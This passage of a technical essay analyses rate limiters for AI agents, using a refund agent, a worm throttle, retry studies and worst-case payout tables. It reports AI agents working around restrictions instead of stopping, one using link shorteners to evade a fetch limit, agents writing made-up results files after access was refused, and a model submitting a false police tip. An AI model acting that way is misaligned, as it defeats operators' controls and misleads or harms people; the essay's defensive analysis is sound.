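    run the refund at start
```

For 100 refunds a day, the spacing I is 14.4 minutes. If 100 requests arrive together at 09:00, the first refund goes out immediately, the second at 09:14:24 and the last at 08:45:36 the next morning. No two refunds are ever closer together than I, so for any T greater than zero

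A(T) = ⌈T/I⌉.

The queue allows 5 refunds in an hour, worth $250, and 100 in 24 hours. A token bucket with b = 100 and the same refill rate allows 104 in an hour and 199 in 24 hours. The queue passes the strict test, A(W) ≤ L, and allows no burst.

The low one-hour figure leaves out the backlog. If `max_wait` equals the tolerance τ, the queue accepts the same requests as the meter, because both compare TAT − now with the same number. Only the payment times differ. A fraudster can therefore get 104 refunds accepted within an hour, though the queue pays only 5 of them in that time. If staff then switch off the agent but leave the queue running, the other 99 go out over the following day and cost another $4,950. Staff need a way to cancel the backlog, so the limiter has to store each waiting refund with its customer and amount, not just a timestamp.

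A queue with no maximum wait is worse. The accounting agent that made 15,000 calls in an hour would fill such a queue with 150 days of refunds, worth $750,000. A backlog also builds when demand is only slightly over the limit. If customers make 120 valid claims a day and the queue releases 100, the backlog grows by 20 a day, and after ten days a new claim waits two days.

A queued refund may be out of date by the time it runs. The missing parcel may have arrived, or a clerk may have already refunded the customer over the phone. The limiter should repeat the permission check when a refund leaves the queue, and drop refunds that have waited too long.

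The agent also needs an immediate answer, because software that calls a tool rarely waits 14 minutes for a response, let alone a day. If the call times out, the agent may request the refund again, and the queue then holds it twice. Immediately returning a receipt with a reference number and the expected payment time avoids this, and lets the agent tell the customer when to expect the money.

### The virus throttle

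Matthew Williamson, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, used a queue of this kind against computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. His paper *Throttling Viruses* (2002) starts from the observation that an infected machine connects to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, whereas a healthy one makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently.

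Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built the program and tried it on real worms. Their throttle watches for the packet that opens each outgoing connection and treats it as follows:

1. The throttle keeps a "working set" of up to five addresses that the machine has recently contacted. A connection to one of these goes through at once.
2. If the address is new and the working set has a free place, the throttle adds the address and lets the connection through.
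3. Otherwise the packet joins a delay queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the packet at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same address. That address replaces the oldest one in the working set. If the queue is empty and the working set is full, the throttle drops the oldest address to make room for a new one.
5. If the queue reaches 100 packets, the throttle blocks all further connection attempts.

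The machine can thus make any number of connections to its five most recent contacts, but only about one a second to new ones.

Twycross and Williamson measured how long the throttle took to cut off an infected machine. They tested it against Nimda, a worm then spreading on the internet, and a harmless test worm with an adjustable speed. The figures for SQLSlammer, another real worm, come from a version of the throttle for a different network protocol.

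| Worm | Connection attempts per second | Time until the cutoff | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 60 | 1.37 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 80 | 1.04 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 150 | 0.21 s | 0 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 |
| SQLSlammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 |

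A worm that tries s new addresses a second adds s to the queue while the throttle removes one, so the queue should reach 100 after about

100/(s − 1) seconds.

This gives 5.3 seconds for the slowest test worm and 1.0 second at 100 attempts a second, close to the measurements. It doesn't fit the fastest cutoffs, because a steady 200 attempts a second produces only four attempts in 0.02 seconds, far too few to fill the queue. The fast worms probably sent their attempts in bursts. Nimda's speed is also uncertain, since the paper's text gives about 200 attempts a second instead of 120.

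By the same formula, a worm that tries two new addresses a second runs for 100 seconds and makes about 100 connections before the cutoff. A worm that tries one a second or fewer is never cut off, because the queue doesn't grow, and it can contact up to 86,400 new machines a day. The slowest worm in the tests was 20 times faster than one address a second.

### Partial coverage and false alarms

The throttle restricts a machine's outgoing traffic but does not prevent a worm from infecting it. To see how much this matters, Twycross and Williamson released the Nimda worm on a network of 16 vulnerable machines and varied the share that had a throttle, running each experiment ten times.

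| Machines with a throttle | Spread of the worm | Worm traffic, compared with no throttles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | all 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
| 25% | all 16, in slightly less time | about 75% |
| 50% | all 16, in slightly less time | less than half |
| 75% | about half the machines in 20 minutes, and still not all 16 after 70 | about 10% |
| 100% | none | falls quickly to zero |

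Throttles on half the machines did not slow the infection, because the other half could still reach every machine on the network. Traffic did fall sooner, because each infected machine with a throttle soon stopped sending. A company that limits eight of its ten refund agents has the same problem, because the two without a limiter can still pay out as much as all ten could before.

The throttle delays a connection before it blocks anything, so a mistake usually delays the user by about a second. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no slowdown. In a simulation with recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network, most connections passed without delay, and the throttle flagged no legitimate traffic as a worm. Twycross and Williamson call these results preliminary. Office computers in 2003 were also probably easier to tell from worms than a busy agent would be. According to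 eWeek, Hewlett-Packard later released the throttle as a product.

The length of the queue served as the alarm. In normal use the queue rarely held more than a handful of packets, so 100 packets was a strong sign of trouble, even though the throttle had no information about the particular worm. The queue's contents are also useful evidence. In IT World Canada's *Time to ‘throttle’ computer viruses*, Williamson points out that on a machine infected with Slammer, 99% of the traffic in the "bucket" would come from the worm.

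A refund queue could use the same cutoff. Suppose it releases one refund every 14.4 minutes and stops the agent when 100 are waiting. An agent stuck in a loop at four requests a second fills the queue in about 25 seconds, and the company has paid out $50 by then. With the exact log, it would have paid out $5,000. If a lost truck leads to 40 valid claims in an hour, about 35 end up waiting and the agent keeps running, though the last customer gets the money about nine hours after the first. A fraudster who asks for one refund every 14.4 minutes never builds up a queue and still collects $5,000 a day.

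The working set suits only some agents. An email agent could write freely to its recent contacts while messages to new addresses wait. For a refund agent, the same rule would be a mistake, since repeated payments to the same few customers are a common sign of fraud.

### What agents do after a refusal

A worm ignores the throttle and keeps sending. A language model reads the refusal, and its next action depends heavily on the wording.

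Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, examined 150 widely used servers for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Thirty rate-limit messages in these servers told the caller what to do next. Twenty of them said to wait and retry, and none named the call to repeat.

They then tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, on 24 tasks in which a tool refused a call because of a rate limit. The table shows how often the agents went on to complete the interrupted step, averaged over the five models.

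| What the refusal told the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 59% |
| The cause alone, a rate limit | 5% |
| The cause and "Wait before retrying." | 6% |
| The cause, and to wait a few seconds and call the named tool again | 88% |

The vague message led to more retries than the accurate one. When the agents learned they had reached a limit, most ended their turn, even if the message included a request to retry later.

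Xu and Wu count a retry as a success because their simulated service accepted the repeated call immediately. Their agents also had no clock. For a refund agent at its daily limit, an immediate retry only produces another refusal, so ending the turn is better, though it leaves the refund undone. An agent that cannot time a 14.4-minute wait needs other software to hold the request and resubmit it afterward.

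Smaller open models are less predictable. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 of them and varied where an error appears in the conversation. In one test, a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. When the error appeared in the tool's response, as it usually does, the agent made 7.7 requests per run with one model and 3.8 with another, and reported the problem in only 67% and 50% of runs respectively. In the other runs it wrote a file of results that it must have made up. When the software repeated the error in a separate message after the failed call, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. The sample was small, with six tasks for each model.

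Firmer wording may not stop the agent. In another test by the same researchers, the software replaced the failed call in the conversation with a note. Llama-3.1-8B kept calling tools in all 60 cases, even when the note ended with "Do not call any tool again." A new message placed after the failed call stopped it in 59 of 60 cases.

An operator also cannot count on stronger models to stop. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

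Retries cost money even when they all fail. *When Agents Do Not Stop* describes an Nvidia sample project in which each tool call adds text to the conversation and triggers another model call, with no limit on the number of rounds. The model therefore has to process a longer conversation each time. A limiter that refuses every refund in such a loop protects the refund money, but the company still pays for the model calls.

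### When a retry is safe

A refund request that times out may have failed, may still be running, or may have succeeded without the agent learning of it. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, consider a retry justified in only two cases. Either there is proof that the first attempt ended without effect and cannot take effect later, or the service guarantees that it will not carry out the same request twice. Services usually give this guarantee through an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses when repeating it. (It has nothing to do with the key against which a limiter counts actions.)

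A limiter's refusal can prove that a refund was not paid, because the limiter decides before the refund happens. The refusal message should make this explicit, for example "refused before execution, nothing paid", so that the agent can tell it from a timeout. A queued refund, by contrast, will still be paid, so a new request without the original idempotency key pays the customer twice.

Agents often duplicate an action when the first attempt takes effect late. Liu and colleagues cite Limbo, another 2026 study, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 65% of such cases and GPT-6 Astra in 25%. None of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original idempotency key caused a duplicate.

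Letting ordinary software attach the idempotency key is safer than leaving it to the model. In RetryBench, GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in all 40 trials when the prompt showed no other key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also showed an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key". The larger models Sol and Terra made no such mistakes.

Services also delete these keys after a while. The simulated service in RetryBench guarantees to keep them for 24 hours, and the last refund in a full queue of 100 waits almost that long. A retry the next day could come too late for the service to recognize it.

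### Holding requests for many agents at once

When several agents share a limit, their retries can collide. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from April 2026 in which 11 coding agents used one account with a model provider at the same time. Three crashed after dropped connections or server errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens of model text. Agyemang and colleagues believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

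HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It limits how many requests are in progress at once and keeps the others waiting. It raises this limit slowly while responses are fast and halves it after an error. It also tracks the provider's rate limits. If at least half of the last 20 requests fail, it rejects all requests for ten seconds and then sends a single request as a test.

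When a request fails for a reason that may be temporary, HiveMind repeats it without telling the agent, which only notices a slower response. The delay before retry number k is

min(d_max, d_base × 2^k + a random amount between 0 and d_base).

The delay doubles with each retry, up to a maximum, and its random part keeps requests that failed together from all retrying at once. If the provider specifies a waiting time, HiveMind uses that instead.

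Agyemang and colleagues tested this with simulated agents that make a series of calls and crash at the first error they receive.

| Agents | Requests allowed per minute | Random errors | Agents that crashed without HiveMind | With HiveMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 20 | 50 | none | 100% | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | none | 100% | 0% |
| 11 | 60 | 13% | 73% | 18% |
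| 20 | 20 | 15% | 100% | 10% |
| 10, with spikes in response time | 60 | none | 100% | 0% |

They also switched off one part at a time in the scenario with 11 agents. Seven agents crashed without the retries, none crashed without the cap on simultaneous requests, and nine crashed with only that cap switched on. Small differences in this test mean little, because the complete system lost no agents here but lost two of 11 (18%) in the main experiment with the same settings.

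The simulation exaggerates the benefit of hiding errors from agents, because its agents crash at their first error, whereas many real agents already retry failed calls themselves. In a test with real models on a local server, no agent crashed with or without HiveMind, but that server queues requests itself, so the test did not reproduce the problem. The argument for central retries is still sound, because if ten agents are refused at the same moment and all retry a minute later, they hit the limit again, whereas a shared queue can send their requests one by one.

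HiveMind's retries would be dangerous for refunds. HiveMind repeats a request after a rate-limit refusal, but also after a dropped connection or a server error, when the first attempt may have gone through. Repeating a model call leads at worst to a second charge for the same text, but repeating a refund can pay the customer twice unless the request includes an idempotency key.

HiveMind can also stop an agent. It gives each agent a token budget, warns the agent when it has used 85%, and at 100% saves its state and shuts it down. The saved state is meant to let the work continue later, which removes one of the main objections to stopping an agent.

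### Whether agents can judge what they have left

A warning at 85% is useful only if the agent changes its plans. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* that a web-search agent took little notice of its budget. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, it averaged 13.8 searches per question when allowed 30 and 14.2 when allowed 100. When a note after each tool response showed the calls used and remaining, the agent with a budget of 10 answered 12.8% of a set of hard questions correctly, about as many as with a budget of 100 and no note (12.6%), and the cost fell by 31%.

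The note also told the agent to make the best use of its remaining resources. That advice suits searches but not refunds, because the company doesn't want the agent to use up its refund limit. An operator who shows a refund agent its remaining allowance should leave that advice out.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell how much more they will need to finish a task. They recorded every step of five models working on tasks without a budget. Then they replayed each recording up to a given step and asked the same model for either a range for the remaining cost or a statement that it could no longer finish within the budget. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, web research, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse, where the budget covered money, time and storage space.

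A range scored zero if it missed the true cost. Otherwise its score was

1 − (width of the range / true remaining cost),

with a minimum of zero. If a task needed another 1,000 tokens, a range of 800 to 1,200 scored 0.6. On the software repairs, no model averaged more than 0.16. Across all the tasks, the share of ranges that contained the true cost varied from 0% to about 50%.

On every task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. After using 60% of the budget on runs that eventually failed, the models still expected to finish in more than 70% of cases, and most recognized the failure only in the last fifth. Skill at the task did not guarantee good estimates. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most research questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges.

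Although the warnings came late, stopping each run when the model first declared it impossible would have cut token use in failed runs by 28% to 64%, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the share of tasks completed by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have had the largest percentage saving, but it also raised the most false alarms. All five models now have successors, which may judge better.

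Lin and colleagues compared the models' warehouse estimates with a straight-line projection, which assumes that costs continue at the average rate so far. The models were usually better at predicting storage space, but the projection was often as good for money. A refund limiter can make this projection without asking the agent. If the agent has issued 60 refunds by 06:00, at that rate it will issue 240 that day and reach the limit at 10:00, which gives staff four hours to find out why.

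## Worst-case totals under the same stated limit

A projection from the average rate gives staff useful warning only if the agent keeps to that rate. A faulty agent, or one under a fraudster's control, can go much faster. The table lists four lengths of time and the most refunds the agent can issue in any period of each length when its operator has promised "100 per 24 hours". It also gives dollar amounts for the shortest and longest periods.

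| Limiter | 1 hour | 24 hours | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 200 ($10,000) | 200 | 800 | 3,100 ($155,000) |
| Two-counter estimate, or bucket with b = 100 and r = 100 a day | about 104 ($5,200) | about 200 | about 800 | about 3,100 ($155,000) |
| Exact log | 100 ($5,000) | 100 | 700 | 3,000 ($150,000) |
| Bucket with b = 20 and r = 80 a day | about 23 ($1,150) | about 100 | about 580 | about 2,420 ($121,000) |
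| Evenly spaced queue | 5 ($250) | 100 | 700 | 3,000 ($150,000) |
| Lifetime cap of 100 | 100 ($5,000) | 100 | 100 | 100 ($5,000) |

The bucket figures come from the formula b + rT, which gives one refund too many over whole days. Rounding can reduce the two-counter estimate's total by slightly more. Under the stricter of its two admission rules, the two-counter method admits at most 99 refunds in any window that follows a busy one, so its true maximum over 30 days is 3,070.

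The fixed window, the two-counter estimate and the large bucket can all exceed the stated limit, since each allows about 200 refunds in 24 hours. The small bucket stays within the limit because its burst and a full day's refill add up to exactly 100.

The exact log looks better in the table than it is, because three of the columns cover whole days. In 24 hours and one minute, the log allows 200 refunds, the queue 101 and the small bucket 100. Operators should calculate the total for their own reaction time instead of relying on the nearest column.

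### One formula for most of the table

Most of these totals follow from a single formula. ATM cells come in whole numbers, so Le Boudec and Thiran also describe limits on them with "stair functions", which rise in steps. Using the spacing I and the tolerance τ from the GCRA, and a step of k actions, the formula for any T greater than zero is

A(T) = k⌈(T + τ)/I⌉.

In words, the agent gets a new batch of k actions every I, and may use a batch up to τ early.

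| Limiter | Batch, k | Spacing, I | Tolerance, τ | Most above the steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 100 | 24 hours | 24 hours | 200 refunds |
| Exact log | 100 | 24 hours | none | 100 refunds |
| Bucket, b = 100 and r = 100 a day | 1 | 14.4 minutes | 23 hours 45.6 minutes | 100 refunds |
| Bucket, b = 20 and r = 80 a day | 1 | 18 minutes | 5 hours 42 minutes | 20 refunds |
| Evenly spaced queue | 1 | 14.4 minutes | none | 1 refund |

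A boundary burst is then a batch that the agent uses a day early.

The last column shows how far the total can rise above the steady rate of k/I. Rounding up adds less than one batch and the tolerance adds kτ/I, so the excess is never more than

k(τ/I + 1).

This is the burst size of the smallest bucket that allows everything the limiter allows, at the same long-run rate. For a fixed window of 100 refunds a day, that bucket would have to hold 200.

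Two limiters with the same figure in the last column can behave differently. The exact log and the large bucket both have an excess of up to 100, but the bucket restores capacity for one refund every 14.4 minutes, while the log restores none for a day. Le Boudec and Thiran prove that a bucket and a stair function impose the same constraint when every action is as large as the step, but warn that this need not hold when the step covers several actions, as it does for the log.

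### The first hour

The excess doesn't grow with time, so it matters most over short periods. In the worst hour, a fixed window allows 40 times as many refunds as the queue, or $10,000 against $250. In the worst two minutes, it allows 200 times as many.

A company that can stop a faulty agent within an hour saves only $200 by replacing the two-counter estimate with an exact log. Using the small bucket lowers the worst-case total for that hour to $1,150, but it also turns away honest customers when many arrive at once. The queue has the lowest total, provided staff also cancel its backlog.

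The best choice also depends on how long the fault lasts. If it lasts less than a day, the queue allows fewer refunds than the small bucket. At 24 hours both allow 100, and after that the small bucket allows fewer because it refills more slowly. Over 30 days, the difference is 580 refunds.

### A month and longer

Over ten days, a fixed window allows 1,100 refunds and an exact log allows 1,000, a difference of 10%. Over 100 days the difference falls to 1%, because nearly all of the total comes from the refill rate.

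The two settings of a bucket show the same effect. With a burst size of b = 100 and a refill rate of r = 100 a day, the 30-day maximum is 3,100 refunds. Cutting only the burst size to 20 lowers the maximum to 3,020, which saves $4,000. Cutting only the refill rate to 80 a day lowers it to 2,500, which saves $30,000. In the worst hour, the burst size matters more. The smaller burst cuts the total from 104 refunds to 24, while the slower refill cuts it only to 103.

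Every limit that refills allows any total, given enough time. The limiters that refill at 100 a day can each allow $1 million in about 200 days, and the small bucket can in about 250 days. Only the lifetime cap bounds the total, at $5,000.

A cap of 100 would also stop the agent permanently after one busy day, so a company would more likely put a larger cap on top of a limit that refills. With the small bucket and a lifetime cap of 1,000 refunds, the agent can issue at most 23 refunds in an hour and $50,000 in total, and it needs at least about 12 days to reach the cap. The cap is meant to make someone decide at that point whether to grant another 1,000.

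### Reading a bucket's capacity as a daily maximum

More than a token bucket's capacity can leave in a day. Hyperlane, which makes software for moving digital currency between blockchains, lets the owner of a connection limit it with a token bucket. The bucket starts full and refills at a rate that would fill an empty bucket in one day. In Hyperlane's example, the capacity is one million USDC.

An attacker can steal more than the bucket's capacity because the bucket refills during the theft. Hyperlane's technical page gives the capacity as the most an attacker can drain "before the bucket empties", which is almost exactly right for a fast theft. A thief who takes everything within a minute gets one million USDC plus the 694 that return in that minute. A thief who spreads the withdrawals so that the bucket only runs dry after 12 hours gets 1.5 million.

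The page presents the limit as a way to give owners time to notice the theft and pause the connection, and it recommends adding a pause function. It doesn't claim that losses end when the bucket is empty. An owner who pauses within an hour loses at most about 1.04 million USDC, close to what someone skimming the page would expect.

The worst-case loss over a day is twice the bucket's capacity. By b + rT, the bucket allows two million USDC in 24 hours, the first million at once and the second as it refills. If a theft begins on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the thief can take 3.5 million.

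The guide for owners, Hyperlane's *configure rate limit ism*, makes the mistake more likely. It describes the limit as a cap "within a rolling 24-hour window" and says an attacker can drain at most the capacity "per day". That is correct as a long-run average, but not for the first day. In a true rolling window, one million USDC taken at 09:00 would count in full until 09:00 the next day. But the guide also says that capacity starts to return "the very next second", so a careful reader can work out the higher total.

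According to the same guide, a transfer over the limit stays pending and can go through once the bucket has refilled, if the software that delivers transfers tries again. This makes the second million easier to steal, because a thief could submit many small transfers at the start and let them go through over the following day. An owner who sees that the limit has blocked a theft should still pause the connection.

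Owners cannot fix this by lowering the refill rate alone, because Hyperlane ties it to the capacity. To keep every 24-hour period under one million USDC, they have to set the capacity to 500,000. Chainlink operators set the two numbers separately, but Chainlink defines capacity as the most that can move "before the bucket is depleted", which can easily be misread in the same way. The mistake can be far larger there, since the sample bucket of 20 tokens allows more than 400 times its capacity in a day.

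### What the totals leave out

The table weights every action equally. That works for $50 refunds, since the hundredth costs as much as the first, but some actions can do serious harm by themselves.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

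Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form among other unintended behaviors, and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. The police took the submitted tip more seriously, noting that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Both assessments are reasonable. The tip apparently took up none of the investigators' time, but only because the website had filtered it out.

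No limiter in the table would have stopped this tip, because all of them, including the queue, let the first action through immediately. Only a limit of zero would have worked, which amounts to a ban on submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal details and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions."

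A token bucket can also block dangerous actions by requiring more tokens for them than the burst size allows. But someone has to identify those actions in advance, and in this case the people who wrote the instructions overlooked one. A limit still helps against repetition. If an agent starts sending false tips to every police force it can find, even a few hundred tips is far too many, but a limit of 100 forms a day keeps the total to that over a weekend.

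The case also suggests that people may take longer than an hour to react. The police did not learn of the tip until Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. Over 81 days, a fixed window or the large bucket would allow about 8,200 refunds, worth $410,000, and the small bucket about 6,500, worth $325,000. A finance team would probably notice missing money sooner than a website's owner would notice one false form, but a slow, steady loss within the daily limit could go unnoticed for weeks.

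The totals also cover only actions that pass through the limiter. Anthropic's report includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool. If the refund agent can reach the payment service another way, for example with a password it finds in a configuration file, the table's figures don't cover what it pays out that way.

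## Setting the burst size and refill rate

A bucket's worst-case total depends on only two settings, the burst size b and the refill rate r. Web services often choose these settings by testing what their servers can handle. The AWS checklist *How do you regulate inbound request rates?* recommends one load test that raises the rate gradually, to find the steady load, and another that starts at full speed, to find the largest burst a system can take without errors. For refunds, this method sets the limits far too high, because a payment service could probably process thousands a minute without an error. The operator has to start instead from the loss the company can accept, then check whether the limit leaves enough room for normal work.

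### Step 1: State the tolerated total

Let M be the largest total the company can tolerate over H, the time someone needs to notice a fault and stop the agent. H starts with the first bad refund, not the first alarm, and should reflect a slow case, such as a fault that begins on a Friday night.

A proposal published by Parity, a blockchain software company, combines automatic caps with an emergency stop for a bridge between blockchains. If a theft runs for 15 minutes before anyone notices, the emergency stop cannot recover what was already taken, so only the caps limit that loss. The proposal cites the absence of incidents at bridges that already have such caps. This is weak evidence, since good code or luck could also explain it, but the reasoning about the first 15 minutes doesn't depend on it.

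M should cover the worst behavior, not the most likely. Spark, whose software moves cryptocurrency between approved investments, assumes that an attacker may fully control the automated operator that makes the transfers. It relies on rate limits, an emergency freeze and other controls to bound the damage. Its rate limit is a token bucket, which Spark describes with a maximum amount (b) and a "slope" (r).

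Suppose the refund company's staff check the list of refunds every morning. A fault can then run for almost 24 hours, so H is 24 hours, and the company decides it can tolerate M = 100 refunds, or $5,000, in that time. It can add a second pair, such as M = 50 refunds and H = 1 hour, for sudden faults that trigger an alarm. The bucket then has to satisfy both pairs.

### Step 2: Require b + rH ≤ M

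A bucket admits at most b + rH actions in time H, so the two settings have to satisfy

b + rH ≤ M.

For a promise of L per W, the tolerated total is L and the time is W. Many operators set b = L and r = L/W, which looks like a direct translation of the promise but allows L + (L/W)W = 2L, as the bucket with b = 100 did. To keep the promise, they have to choose b first and then set

r = (L − b)/W,

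which gives b + rW = b + (L − b) = L.

The mistake is understandable, because the first translation is correct in one direction. In *On Traffic Characterization in Time-Sensitive Networking and Deterministic Networking*, Jiang (2026) proves that traffic with at most N packets in any interval of length T always fits a bucket with b = N and r = N/T, provided no two packets arrive at the same instant. An agent that keeps to 100 refunds in any 24 hours would therefore never exceed the limit of a bucket with b = 100 and r = 100 a day.

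A bucket derived from a limit of N actions per window does not generally guarantee that limit. Jiang also shows that, in the standard's terms, a bucket guarantees at most b packets in any interval of length 1/r. For the refund bucket, 1/r is 14.4 minutes, so translating "100 per 24 hours" into a bucket and back produces "100 per 14.4 minutes". In Jiang's results, the round trip returns the original limit only when N is 1.

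The table shows settings that keep the promise of 100 refunds per 24 hours.

| Burst size, b | Highest refill rate, r | Worst hour | Long-run average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 an hour | 5 refunds | 99 refunds |
| 20 | 3.3 an hour | 23 refunds | 80 refunds |
| 38 | 2.6 an hour | 40 refunds | 62 refunds |
| 50 | 2.1 an hour | 52 refunds | 50 refunds |
| 80 | 0.8 an hour | 80 refunds | 20 refunds |
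| 100 | none | 100 refunds | none |

Each refund added to the burst size lowers the refill rate by one refund a day. In the last row the refill rate is zero, so the bucket becomes a lifetime cap of 100 refunds.

### Step 3: Fit the bucket to normal work

A log of normal work shows which row of that table the agent needs. For any refill rate, the operator can run the log through a leaky bucket with no maximum and record the highest level:

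```
level = 0
highest = 0
last = time of the first refund
for each refund in the log, in order of time:
    level = max(0, level - r * (time - last)) + 1
    highest = max(highest, level)
    last = time
```

The highest level, rounded up to a whole number, is the smallest burst size that would have refused nothing.

Suppose customers are owed 12 refunds at 09:00, 8 at 10:00 and 30 at 14:00.

| | r = 4 an hour | r = 2.5 an hour |
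|---|---|---|
| Level after 12 refunds at 09:00 | 12 | 12 |
| Level after 8 refunds at 10:00 | 12 − 4 + 8 = 16 | 12 − 2.5 + 8 = 17.5 |
| Level after 30 refunds at 14:00 | 16 − 16 + 30 = 30 | 17.5 − 10 + 30 = 37.5 |
| Burst size needed | 30 | 38 |
| Most refunds in 24 hours, b + 24r | 126 ($6,300) | 98 ($4,900) |

Both buckets admit all 50 refunds, but only the one with the slower refill stays under 100 refunds in 24 hours. It also passes the second test from step 1, because it admits at most about 40 refunds in any hour.

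The bucket with the smaller burst is safer only if staff react quickly. The totals 30 + 4H and 38 + 2.5H are equal after 5 hours and 20 minutes. A company that always stops a faulty agent sooner than that loses less with b = 30 and r = 4, while one that checks every morning loses less with b = 38 and r = 2.5.

A formula gives the required burst size for every refill rate at once. Luangsomboon, Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic*, define a burstiness curve E(τ), the most traffic in any stretch of length τ in a record. They show that the largest backlog at a link with rate r, which is the same as the highest level in the bucket, is

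max over τ of {E(τ) − rτ}.

The sample day has 30 refunds at one instant, 38 within four hours and 50 within five. With a refill rate of r refunds an hour, the bucket has to hold the largest of 30, 38 − 4r and 50 − 5r. For rates up to 4 an hour, the largest is 50 − 5r, so raising the rate by one refund an hour reduces the required burst size by five. Above 4 an hour, the required size stays at 30, because the bucket has no time to refill between refunds that arrive at the same moment.

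Adding a day's refill gives a 24-hour total of 50 + 19r before rounding, which stays at or below 100 if r is at most 2.63 an hour. If every day looks like the sample, r must also be at least 50/24, or about 2.08 an hour, because otherwise the level rises from one day to the next. The chosen rate of 2.5 is within this range.

A single unusual event can determine the result. Luangsomboon and colleagues tested their measures on a data-center record of about a million packets over almost six minutes, with one large spike. The spike caused a backlog even on a link 20 times faster than the average traffic. When they replaced 0.7 seconds around the spike with ordinary traffic, a noticeable backlog appeared only on heavily used links. On the sample day, removing the 30 refunds at 14:00 would reduce the required burst size at r = 2.5 from 38 to 18.

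Before fitting a bucket to a request log, the operator should find out what caused the largest bursts. The bucket should have room for bursts with a legitimate cause, such as a lost truck. The operator should delete bursts caused by a fault from the log, or the new limit will let the same fault through again. The log should also include valid requests that an older limiter refused, and count a request with several retries only once. It should cover more than one day, because several busy days in a row can raise the bucket's level higher than any one of them would alone.

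An operator may not want a burst size that covers every burst in the log. *Quasi-Deterministic Burstiness Bound for Aggregate of Independent, Periodic Flows* (2023) considers many senders with regular schedules that start at random moments. The total burst is largest if they all send at once, but that may be very unlikely, so the paper looks for a burst size that is sufficient with a chosen probability. A refund company could similarly take the highest level on each day of the past year and choose the burst size that covers 99% of days. The company can't calculate the probability as the paper does, though, because refund requests aren't independent (one lost truck produces 30 at once).

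### Step 4: Stack limits for different lengths of time

A single bucket rarely sets the right limit for every time period. The fitted bucket enforces the daily limit, but it lets a faulty agent issue 38 refunds within seconds and 1,838 over a month. A second, smaller bucket can limit refunds in the first few minutes, and a lifetime cap can limit the total.

As with two buckets, the combined bound is the smallest of the separate ones. The Internet's scheme for reserving network capacity uses this rule. Le Boudec and Thiran give its traffic specification as

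min(M + pt, rt + b),

where M means the maximum packet size, not the tolerated total, and p is the peak rate.

For the refund agent, the operator could combine a bucket with b = 5 that refills at one token a minute, the bucket with b = 38 that refills at 2.5 tokens an hour, and a lifetime cap of 500.

| Length of the stretch | Small bucket | Large bucket | Lifetime cap | Combined total | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
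| 1 minute | 6 | 38 | 500 | 6 | $300 |
| 1 hour | 65 | 40 | 500 | 40 | $2,000 |
| 24 hours | 1,445 | 98 | 500 | 98 | $4,900 |
| 30 days | 43,205 | 1,838 | 500 | 500 | $25,000 |

Under continuous abuse, the total is limited by the small bucket for about the first 34 minutes, then by the large bucket until about 7.7 days, and by the cap after that. At the normal rate of 50 refunds a day, someone has to renew the cap every ten days.

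*Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, shows the same change from one limit to the next with two buckets. One has b = 1.5 and refills at one packet per millisecond, and the other has b = 6 and refills at one packet per five milliseconds. The fastest sequence that satisfies both sends packets at 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 10, 15 and 20 milliseconds. The small bucket determines the spacing of the first seven packets. After that the large bucket is nearly empty, so its slower refill rate limits the sender.

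Adding a small limit can block normal work. The bucket with b = 5 can accept only 5 of the 30 refunds at 14:00, and if it refuses the excess, 35 of the day's 50 customers don't get their refunds at first. The small bucket should therefore delay refunds instead of refusing them. The last refund of the 14:00 batch would then go out at 14:25, a delay few customers would notice. A faulty agent still couldn't pay out more than 6 refunds in its first minute.

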